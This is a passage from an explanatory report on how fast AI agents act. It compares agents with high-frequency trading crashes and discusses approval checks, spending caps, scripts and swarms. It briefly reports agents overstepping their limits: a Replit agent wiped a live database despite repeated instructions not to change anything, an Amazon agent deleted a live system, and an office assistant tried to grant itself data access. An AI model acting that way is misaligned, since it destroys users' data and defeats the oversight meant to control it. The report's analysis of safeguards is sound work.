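| Only at the end | 276 |

Frequent checks take time, but with fewer checks, more work has to be repeated after an error. The best schedule in the table still adds 22% to the job's time. At 99.9% success per step, checking every 25 steps would add only about 7%, so a more reliable model can finish sooner even if it generates text no faster.

Errors cluster in tasks that the model finds hard, so the 37%, which assumes independent errors, is too pessimistic. If an agent made no errors on half its tasks and failed 2% of steps on the other half, its average error rate would still be 1%, but it would complete 57% of the tasks without an error. Clustering also makes retries less useful, because a model that has misunderstood a task may fail in the same way every time, as with the repeated file edits in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

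Agents can also recover from errors. If the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they matter, the 1% error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 90%. Recovery depends partly on the person in charge. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found firm evidence of eventual success, such as passing tests, in 15% of those led by experts in the subject and 4% of those led by novices.

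Even the best models are less consistent than a single test suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the questions in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time.

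Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, and the models answered without tools, so the scores don't measure an agent's error rate per step. The top five models all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so retrying would often help if something could recognise the right answer. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text, which matters for agents that work from screenshots.

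Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, measured how checking affected the speed of a real project. One agent managed others that built 11 features for a phone app overnight, one at a time. For each feature, an agent wrote a plan, built the feature, and made tests and a screen recording to show that it worked. Two other models reviewed the result, and the agent fixed the problems and showed again that the feature worked. The job took 14.6 hours, or about 80 minutes per feature, and the model was active for only 26% of that time. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would have made the job 1.35 times as fast. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features, though they may not have been equally hard.

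Agents still need human help with some long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that its researchers gave to agents between January and July. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. The need is shrinking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. It adds that work that looks finished can still need a lot of correction.

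### Quotas, spending caps and access checks

Providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute, partly because computing capacity is scarce. If a service allows 60 requests a minute and a company runs 200 agents on one account, each agent gets one step every 200 seconds, however fast the model is.

A spending cap limits how many actions an agent can take, not how fast it takes them. At the earlier estimate of about 2 cents per GPT-6 Astra step at standard speed and 12 cents in Ultrafast mode, $100 buys roughly 4,800 standard steps or 800 fast ones. An agent that never waited for a tool would spend the $100 in about six hours at standard speed or 16 minutes in Ultrafast mode.

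A third of the 2,063 developers surveyed by the research firm SlashData said they limit their agents' independence because they can't predict what a task will cost, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる*. Only 7% said nothing limits their agents' independence. Engineering managers told SlashData that developers often use up their token allowances early and struggle to get more.

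Many websites also try to block agents and other automated traffic. Such traffic now exceeds human traffic on the web, according to Cloudflare data cited in ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* One common barrier is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. On the interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts (26%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 (41%). When a site blocks an agent, the user may have to take over at human speed.

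Payment and identity checks can deliberately require a person to act. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an AI office assistant was supposed to request access to some data but tried to grant it within seconds, because a tester had mentioned a deadline. The article recommends that each approval cover a single action and expire if unused. For riskier actions, it says the person should confirm with something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. A bank imposes the same kind of wait when it asks a customer to confirm a large payment on her phone.

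### Removing the human checks

The case for removing human approval also rests on safety. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where people caught 13.6%. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Business customers who switched to the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the last two comparisons may partly reflect different people doing different work. A commentator on Mondaq, a site for professional advice, argues that people can no longer follow the fastest and most complex agents, so other software has to watch them and alert people, but still advises most companies not to give such agents consequential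 jobs yet.

A fast agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. ITmedia's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that wiped a company's live database, destroying more than 1,200 records, after its user had told it 11 times not to change anything. At Amazon, an engineer wanted to fix a minor bug in a tool that tracks customers' costs, but an agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one region of China. An attentive reviewer would probably have stopped either deletion.

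A better check may also fail to reduce accidents if it lets agents take more actions. Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through 86 of the 100 dangerous actions, while the automated check would let through 11. But if the agents proposed ten times as many actions because they no longer had to wait for approval, the automated check would let through 110.

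Engineers who use automatic approval tend to keep manual checks where mistakes would be serious. One engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and two others don't let agents send messages to colleagues without asking first. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Such checks needn't slow most work. In its February study, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. If an agent acted every five seconds and asked for approval only for irreversible actions, it would need a decision roughly every ten minutes. One person taking 30 seconds per decision could keep up with about 20 such agents, or about two if the agents became ten times as fast.

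## How trading machines overtook human reaction time

Trading firms stopped asking people to approve individual orders years ago. In high-frequency trading, programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds or microseconds, while people supervise whole strategies. Markets have already dealt with machines that act faster than anyone can review their actions, and have tried several ways to control them.

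### From a price update to an order

Many high-frequency trades exploit a brief gap between two related prices. For example, the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY, a fund traded on exchanges near New York, both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. When the E-mini rises, SPY should rise too, but for a moment someone is still offering SPY at the old price.

A trading program receives the new E-mini price from the exchange's data feed and compares it with the offer. If the difference is larger than the cost of trading, the program sends an order to buy. The firm that made the offer has its own program, which tries to cancel the offer. The purchase goes through only if the exchange processes the buy order before the cancellation. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

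*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how an exchange handles an order. The order passes through a firewall to a gateway, which checks it and translates it for the exchange's computers. A sequencer puts the orders from all the gateways into a single line for each stock. The matching engine takes them one at a time and either pairs each order with an offer or reports that it came too late. On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, the exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result. The fastest trading firms could get a new order to the exchange 29 microseconds after that. People need about 231 milliseconds to press a button when they see a signal, about 8,000 times as long as those firms took.

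Firms reached such speeds partly by moving their computers closer to the exchange. Over optical fibre, a signal from a computer 50 kilometres away takes 500 microseconds to travel to the exchange and back. The round trip takes one microsecond for a firm that rents space in the exchange's own building and connects through 100 metres of cable.

Faster links help when the news comes from another city. Chicago and New York are about 1,150 kilometres apart. A signal takes at least 5.8 milliseconds to travel that distance by fibre and 3.8 by microwave, because signals move faster through air than through glass. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017), a paper on sub-second trading networks, cites a transatlantic cable designed to save traders 5 milliseconds.

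Firms also moved their trading rules from software to programmed chips. An ordinary processor has to copy an incoming message into memory and work through a list of instructions. On a programmed chip, engineers wire the circuits for one task, such as comparing two prices, so the chip can start processing a message that is still arriving.

### Two decades of shrinking delays

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) used exchange data with millisecond timestamps to measure how long price gaps between the E-mini and SPY lasted. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. A typical gap was already too short for a person to act on in 2005, so from then on machines were mainly competing with each other.

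The profit from each gap stayed about the same throughout, but faster firms took it from slower ones. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth around $75 million a year.

Estimating the value of all such races is harder, because ordinary market data records only the winners. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large stocks over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed orders and cancellations. They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first.

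They found about 537 races a day for each stock in the FTSE 100 index, or roughly one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later than the losing one but passed through a quicker gateway. For the average stock, the races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

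The average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races, mostly by sniping other traders' offers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 50 pence for every £10,000 traded, and that similar races in stock markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and other reasonable definitions of a race give figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

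| Year | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Median price gap, E-mini and SPY | 97 milliseconds |
| 2011 | Median price gap, E-mini and SPY | 7 milliseconds |
| 2015 | Fastest reaction to an exchange message, London | 29 microseconds |
| 2015 | Most common winning margin, London | 5–10 microseconds |

By 2021, firms were measuring some advantages in nanoseconds, and there were reports of dedicated satellite links between markets on different continents.

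The share of trading done by machines is less clear than their speed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people still handled most trades. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that 16 high-frequency accounts produced 34% of E-mini volume on 3–5 May 2010, in a market where more than 10,000 accounts traded each day. In 2011, major exchanges in Europe and the United States reported that automated traders, including much slower programs, took part in 30% to 75% of transactions. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a study of sudden price jumps, describes the market of 2021 as almost purely machine trading. These figures measure different things in different markets, so they don't establish where the share of high-frequency trading levelled off, but the share of automated trading of all kinds seems to be close to its maximum.

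### Price jumps that people can't follow

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price movements that ended before a person could respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they report 18,520 such movements in stock prices between 2006 and 2011. The price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, according to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013).

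Johnson and colleagues argue that only machines interact in crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. They say this makes extreme price movements frequent.

The number of events is better established than their cause. A person could start one by sending an order too large for the market, which the exchange would carry out in milliseconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* gives human traders' behaviour as a possible alternative explanation. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* notes that market volatility rose along with the cumulative number of events, and suggests that these small fractures may build up to a large crisis. The shared rise is weak evidence for this, since a cumulative count can only go up and will appear to track anything else that is rising.

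In a laboratory market, researchers can change the machines' speed and keep everything else the same. For *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues ran seven 20-minute markets in 2011, each with six people and six trading programs. Each trader received a private limit, either the highest price to pay or the lowest to accept, and kept the difference between that limit and the trade price as profit. In four markets the programs acted every ten seconds, and in the other three every tenth of a second.

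Efficiency, the share of the theoretically available profit that traders earned, was 96.0% in markets with slow programs and 93.6% in markets with fast ones. The drop came from the people, whose efficiency fell from 96.3% to 90.6%, while the programs did about equally well at both speeds.

Cartlidge and colleagues suspect that people could take slow programs into account when planning their own trades, but found fast ones confusing or failed to notice them. They also expect the effect to shrink when programs make up most of the market. The participants were 42 postgraduate students with no trading experience, so professionals might have coped better. Real markets became cheaper to trade in as machines took over, mostly in the early years, so the experiment doesn't show that automation as a whole did harm. But it suggests that a machine can be too fast for the people who share a market with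 it, even when the extra speed brings the machine no benefit.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC, which regulates the stock market, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

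Traders were already nervous about European government debt, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's last sale of that size had taken more than five hours and combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time. This time the program's only rule was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

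High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon began reselling them, often to each other. That raised the trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, a program with a 9% target sells 9,000 in the next minute. If they trade the same contracts among themselves twice as often, it sells 18,000, even though demand hasn't grown.

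The price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the value of outstanding offers to buy fell to less than 1% of its morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. The sell program kept running until about 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts as the price rose. This suggests that the lack of buyers mattered at least as much as the seller.

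Individual stocks had a second crisis after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the price data was correct, how much money was at risk and whether exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some trades went through at a cent and others at $100,000, based on placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

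Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before to test whether high-frequency traders caused the crash. They conclude that these traders did not cause it but made it worse. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, long-term investors tried to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The 16 high-frequency accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, on that day or any other, so they could not have absorbed the difference.

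High-frequency traders made the fall worse by trading in the direction the price was moving. On the three normal days, they bought 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it didn't move. Slower market makers, whose business is to offer both to buy and to sell, bought about 14 fewer. High-frequency traders often took the last contracts at a given price just before it changed, which left everyone else with a worse price. In calm markets this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds, but when few buyers are left it can deepen a fall.

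### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a routine software update. A technician copied the new program to seven of the eight computers that sent out Knight's orders and missed the eighth. That computer still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched that function on.

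The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once counted the shares it bought so that it would stop when the order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth computer, which kept sending smaller orders for them without stopping when they were complete. This led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold.

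Human reaction time mattered less than Knight's missing safeguards. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as trading began, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no automatic stop.

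### Halts, limits, delays and batches

A trading halt gives people and programs time to return to a market. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a rule that regulators and exchanges tested after the 2010 crash, which stopped trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credits its five-second pause with letting traders enter the orders that led to the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and one crash can't prove it, but the timing is consistent with it.

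Five seconds is long enough for programs to replace their orders but not for people to understand what has happened. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A halt also blocks anyone who urgently needs to trade. The crisis in individual stocks grew worse because firms stopped their own programs at different times, each removing buyers from a market that was still open. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend short pauses for the whole market, followed by an auction that brings everyone back together.

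Pre-trade limits block a bad order before it reaches the exchange. Since 2011 an SEC rule has required American brokers to have controls that stop clearly mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. These controls work at machine speed without human attention. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

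But someone has to choose the limits in advance, and tight limits block legitimate trades. Limits on individual firms also do little about harm that many firms cause together. In the 2010 crash, for example, high-frequency traders kept their holdings as small as usual.

Some exchanges have tried to make speed matter less by adding deliberate delays, called speed bumps. If every message waits equally long, the fastest firm still arrives first, so a delay helps only when the exchange exempts some messages from it. Suppose a sniper's order arrives 10 microseconds before the seller's cancellation. If the exchange holds new orders for a millisecond but lets cancellations through immediately, the seller cancels in time. The objection is that offers become less reliable, because a seller can withdraw one after noticing that buyers are on their way.

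At least five exchanges proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, but Aquilina and colleagues found that regulators did not broadly agree on whether to intervene. Delays may also interact in ways that are hard to predict. *To slow, or not to slow?* shows half a second of American trading in which reports from different exchanges arrived with different delays, so trades from different moments appeared together.

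Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. Chicago Booth notes that most exchanges already open the day with such an auction.

Suppose a seller offers a share at £100 and news raises its value to £101. In continuous trading, the first buyer to respond gains £1. In a batch auction, buyers who have seen the news must outbid each other, so the price rises to nearly £101, and the seller has until the auction to withdraw the offer. Being 10 microseconds faster would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which make up one ten-thousandth of the time. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. In a letter to the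 CFTC, Budish and colleagues add that markets would be deeper and so less prone to small flash crashes.

The 17% figure was calculated from London data rather than measured in a trial. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another would face some uncertainty if one market ran in batches and the other ran continuously. Firms that profit from the current system have good reason to oppose batch auctions. The auctions would reduce the reward for speed, but they would not put people back in control, because the tenth of a second between auctions is less than half the time a person needs to press a button.

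### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Competition for scarce things could push agents to act faster, much as it pushed trading firms. When an airline cancels a flight, 150 passengers' agents may compete for a few dozen seats. Making all the agents ten times as fast would not add any seats, just as the profit from each price gap stayed the same between 2005 and 2011 as trading firms got faster. The airline could remove the advantage of speed by collecting requests for a minute and then assigning the seats together, as in a batch auction. But for much of what agents do now, such as writing code or sales letters, being a few microseconds faster doesn't determine who gets paid.

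Both kinds of program also benefit from machine-readable systems. A message to an exchange has fixed fields for the stock, price, quantity and direction, and the exchange replies in about 150 microseconds. An airline's server that takes three seconds to reply is 20,000 times slower. Few companies have as much reason to speed up their software as an exchange whose customers pay for speed.

Trading programs and AI agents differ most in how they make decisions. A trading program is fast because it applies a rule that people worked out beforehand. An agent's model has to work out what to do at each step. A half-second wait for its first token is already 17,000 times as long as the fastest London trading firms needed to react. Even Nvidia's Groq rack takes about 291 microseconds to generate one token, ten times as long as those firms' entire reaction, so a language model that chose each trade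 itself would lose every race to trade first.

Narrow rules are not necessarily safer, however. The sell program in 2010 ignored the price because its rules did not include it, and Knight's old function could not detect that it had already filled its orders. An agent that reads the results of its actions might detect either problem. But it could also misjudge an unfamiliar situation in a way that no one thought to test for, whereas engineers can check a fixed rule against past data.

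Agents can get ahead of their supervisors without acting in microseconds. In the 45 minutes that Knight's error lasted, 200 agents that each acted every five seconds would take 108,000 actions. As at Knight, the people in charge might see quite early that something was wrong but take much longer to find out what to switch off.

*The Millisecond Meridian* (Fair Observer, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that trading programs from different institutions often follow similar signals and so withdraw together when markets are under stress. Thousands of agents running on the same model could plausibly also react in the same way at the same time, but the article offers no measurements, even for trading.

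Market safeguards only partly carry over to AI agents. Spending caps and request quotas work like pre-trade limits, because software can check a number before an action goes through. A limit that catches every harmful email or careless database change is much harder to write. An exchange can halt all trading in a contract because every order passes through its matching engine, whereas agents act through thousands of unconnected services. A model provider can suspend its own customers, but not people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. After the 2010 crash, exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades because they had a record of every trade and agreed rules for cancelling them, but an email can't be recalled once someone has read it.

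## Acting fast without a fast model

An AI agent can gain some of a trading program's speed by writing a program to act for it. The people who run agents can also give urgent choices to a smaller model or run many copies of a large one. All three methods let agents act faster than people even if each call to a large model takes seconds.

### Writing a program that does the acting

Suppose a company wants 10,000 customer addresses put in the same format. An agent that handled each address separately, at five seconds each, would need almost 14 hours. An agent that instead spent 60 seconds writing a script (a short program) to make all the changes in 10 seconds would finish in 70 seconds, about 700 times as fast. Even for 20 addresses, writing a script would save time.

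But the agent has to put all its judgment into the script before the first change, so it can't judge each case. A script that expands "St" to "Street" will correct "12 High St" but also turn "St Andrews" into "Street Andrews". The model would have noticed the difference if it had read the addresses one by one. If 2% of the addresses contain a saint's name, the script damages 200 records in ten seconds. A supervisor who takes a second to react lets 1,000 changes through.

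The agent can catch some of the script's mistakes by testing it on a sample. If 2% of the changes are wrong, an agent that checks 100 random ones has an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one change in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10%. The agent can also save the old records, or have the script set aside any address that doesn't fit the expected pattern.

Supervision can even get easier, because a person can read a 30-line script in a few minutes, whereas checking 10,000 changes at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. But one careless approval of the script then covers all 10,000 changes.

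An agent can also write a program in advance and leave it waiting for an event. The traveller's agent could have left one running to hold the first seat below a set price as soon as the airline cancelled her flight. The program would then react without calling a model. In SwarmWorld, a simulated world built at MIT, 200 agents wrote control programs for devices that monitored their surroundings. Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo, không cần giao tiếp* describes one agent that set a device to switch on at a humidity of 0.35, and another that copied the program and raised the threshold to 0.50. The researchers later removed all the agents and left the devices running through droughts, pollution and storms.

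Request limits slow scripts too. At 60 requests a minute, the 10,000 changes would take nearly three hours.

### Using a smaller model for urgent choices

A script is little use when every case needs fresh judgment, but a smaller model may still be fast enough. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much quality is worth giving up for speed, using open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

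They also compressed the models by using fewer bits for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 can make a model up to twice as fast with almost no loss of quality. Going to 4 bits can make it up to four times as fast but often ruins it. Kang and colleagues therefore mixed the two. For each layer, they measured how much 4-bit rounding changed the output:

error = ‖A16 − A4‖ / ‖A16‖

Here A16 and A4 are the lists of numbers the layer produces at 16 bits and 4 bits, and the double bars mean the overall size of a list. The researchers cut the layers with the smallest errors to 4 bits and kept the rest at 8.

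One test was a trading simulation in which each model started with $10,000 and followed second-by-second Nvidia and Amazon share prices from 5 August 2024. The model decided whether to trade whenever the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeded 2%. The simulated exchange gave faster models better prices.

In the other test, the models played the fighting game Street Fighter against each other, with 40 matches per pair. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses.

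| Test | Weights | Compression | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | None (16 bits) | 1,302 ms | +17.2% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 20% of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 40% of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | +12.9% |
| Trading | 7 billion | None | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |
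| Fighting | 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | Elo −0.44 |
| Fighting | 3 billion | None | 349 ms | Elo 0.25 |
| Fighting | 3 billion | 8 bits | 222 ms | Elo 2.19 |
| Fighting | 3 billion | 30% of layers at 4 bits | 195 ms | Elo 5.99 |
| Fighting | 1.5 billion | 8 bits | 142 ms | Elo −1.25 |

The largest model, moderately compressed, traded best. Smaller models often missed profitable patterns, and the 7-billion-weight model lost more money when it ran faster. The largest model earned nothing when 60% or more of its layers were compressed to 4 bits.

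The model that played the fighting game best was much smaller, because the game's strategy is fairly simple and a late move often fails. But responding in less than about 200 milliseconds didn't help, because a character needs that long to complete an action. The smallest model responded faster than that and made poor moves.

The broad differences between the two tests are more convincing than the exact settings. In 40 matches each against the uncompressed version of the same model, the best fighter won 32 (80%) and plain 8-bit compression won 29 (72.5%), a difference that could easily be luck. The trading results come from two stocks on one day, and Kang and colleagues reported only the best mixed setting for each model, so a gain of 26.5% doesn't show what such an agent would earn in a real market.

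The best fighter, a language model running on a gaming graphics card, chose a move in 195 milliseconds, less time than people take to press a button in response to a single expected signal. So a language model can already match human reaction time if the decision is simple and the reply is short.

### What language-model trading agents can do

Kang and colleagues call their simulation high-frequency trading, but their best trader took about 25,000 times as long to respond as the fastest firms in London did in 2015. Other researchers use the term even more loosely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, kept their agent's explanations short to stay within the time limits of high-frequency trading, then tested it on prices four hours apart, which would leave ample time for an agent to think for a minute. It predicted the direction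 of the E-mini correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar system without long-term memory. Random guessing scored only 41%, rather than the expected 50% or so, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the results.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists latency among the main problems for language-model traders. It distinguishes agents that react directly to the market from those that reflect or plan first. The survey also found that only 47 of 80 systems tested in simulated or real trading reported explicit transaction costs. These costs add up with frequent trading, so leaving them out overstates the performance of the fastest agents most.

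A system can use a small, fast model for most cases and pass only the hard ones to a larger, slower model. Suppose the small model answers in 0.2 seconds and passes one case in ten to a model that takes 5 seconds. Decisions then take 0.7 seconds on average, but the hard cases take 5.2 seconds, slightly longer than if they had gone straight to the large model. The small model also has to identify which cases are hard, and it may give its highest confidence scores to cases it gets wrong.

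Kang and colleagues used a simpler filter in their simulation, a fixed rule that called the model only when the price gap was wide enough. A fast rule can also take a safe temporary step, such as withdrawing all offers, while a larger model chooses the next action.

Some systems put the large model in charge instead. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), an engineer's blog post, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus directed other Claude models, some of them smaller, on search tasks. The large model plans, and the smaller ones carry out the many quick steps.

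### Many copies, many actions

Running more copies of an agent raises their combined action rate almost in proportion, as long as the jobs are separate. If one agent takes a step every five seconds while sorting one customer's email, 10,000 agents sorting 10,000 customers' email can take 2,000 steps a second. The main limits are the number of chips and how many requests the email service accepts.

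Progress on a single problem grows more slowly, partly because some steps must wait for the results of others. BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.6 Unveils ‘Swarm’ Agent Teams* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 could split large searches among up to 100 agents, which shortened the longest chain of dependent steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5. If all 100 agents were in use, Amdahl's law implies that they could share only 67% to 79% of the work.

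Agents also need time to coordinate. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes 50 agents that had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to treat one block of wheat.

Larger groups can also find it harder to agree. Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard gave each agent a view of part of a national flag and let the group discuss which country it belonged to. The game ended when at least 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds, or when time ran out. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, groups of 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that mixing models helped, and that clear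 human instructions helped more than extra agents. The number 16 is specific to a game that requires near-unanimity, whereas a team looking for a bug needs only one member to find it.

### Naam's argument about diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that swarms, large groups of agents working in parallel, are much better at saving time than at solving harder problems. He distinguishes several ways in which results can grow with the number of agents:

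- In linear growth, twice as many agents produce twice as much, as with separate email accounts.
- In a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many.
- In logarithmic growth, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If 10 agents score 60 on a test and 100 score 65, then 1,000 would score 70.
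- In growth slower than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the score may stop rising altogether.

Naam concludes that, on the clearest evidence, larger teams' gains on hard problems fall in the last two groups. Such gains would be far smaller than some forecasts of self-improving AI assume, and even a billion copies of today's models might not make repeated breakthroughs. He admits that there are few experiments and that better teamwork could change this conclusion.

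Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support both halves of his argument. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

A Stanford study suggests that some apparent benefits of teaming up AI agents come from using more computing power. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the researchers compared single agents with five kinds of team on two reasoning benchmarks. With equal computing power, the single agent almost always did at least as well, probably because agents lose information when they pass work to each other. Teams did better when the researchers had heavily corrupted the text. The models are now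 old, the tasks involved no tools, and the comparison ignores time. Someone facing a deadline may be willing to pay for ten times the computing to finish sooner.

Benchmark scores are also an imperfect test of Naam's claim about harder problems. No score can exceed 100%, so a team's gains must shrink as it nears that limit, even if it could solve harder problems that the benchmark doesn't contain.

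Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much time swarms save. Ord borrows a formula that economists use for human teams:

relative speed = N^λ

N is the number of agents, and λ (lambda) measures how well they can share the work. If λ is 1, 100 agents finish 100 times as fast as one. If λ is 0, they finish no faster. Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for people. The table uses these values, with each agent assumed to act every five seconds.

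| Agents | Actions per hour | Speed on one problem if λ = 0.5 | Speed on one problem if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 72,000 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 100 times | 630 times |

At λ = 0.5, 100 agents finish in a tenth of the time one agent would take, but use ten times as much agent time in total. The last row is the least certain, since λ could fall as teams grow. These figures describe how soon a team finishes a problem it can solve, while Naam's pessimism is mostly about problems that a smaller team couldn't solve at all, so they don't contradict him.

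### What large swarms have done in mathematics

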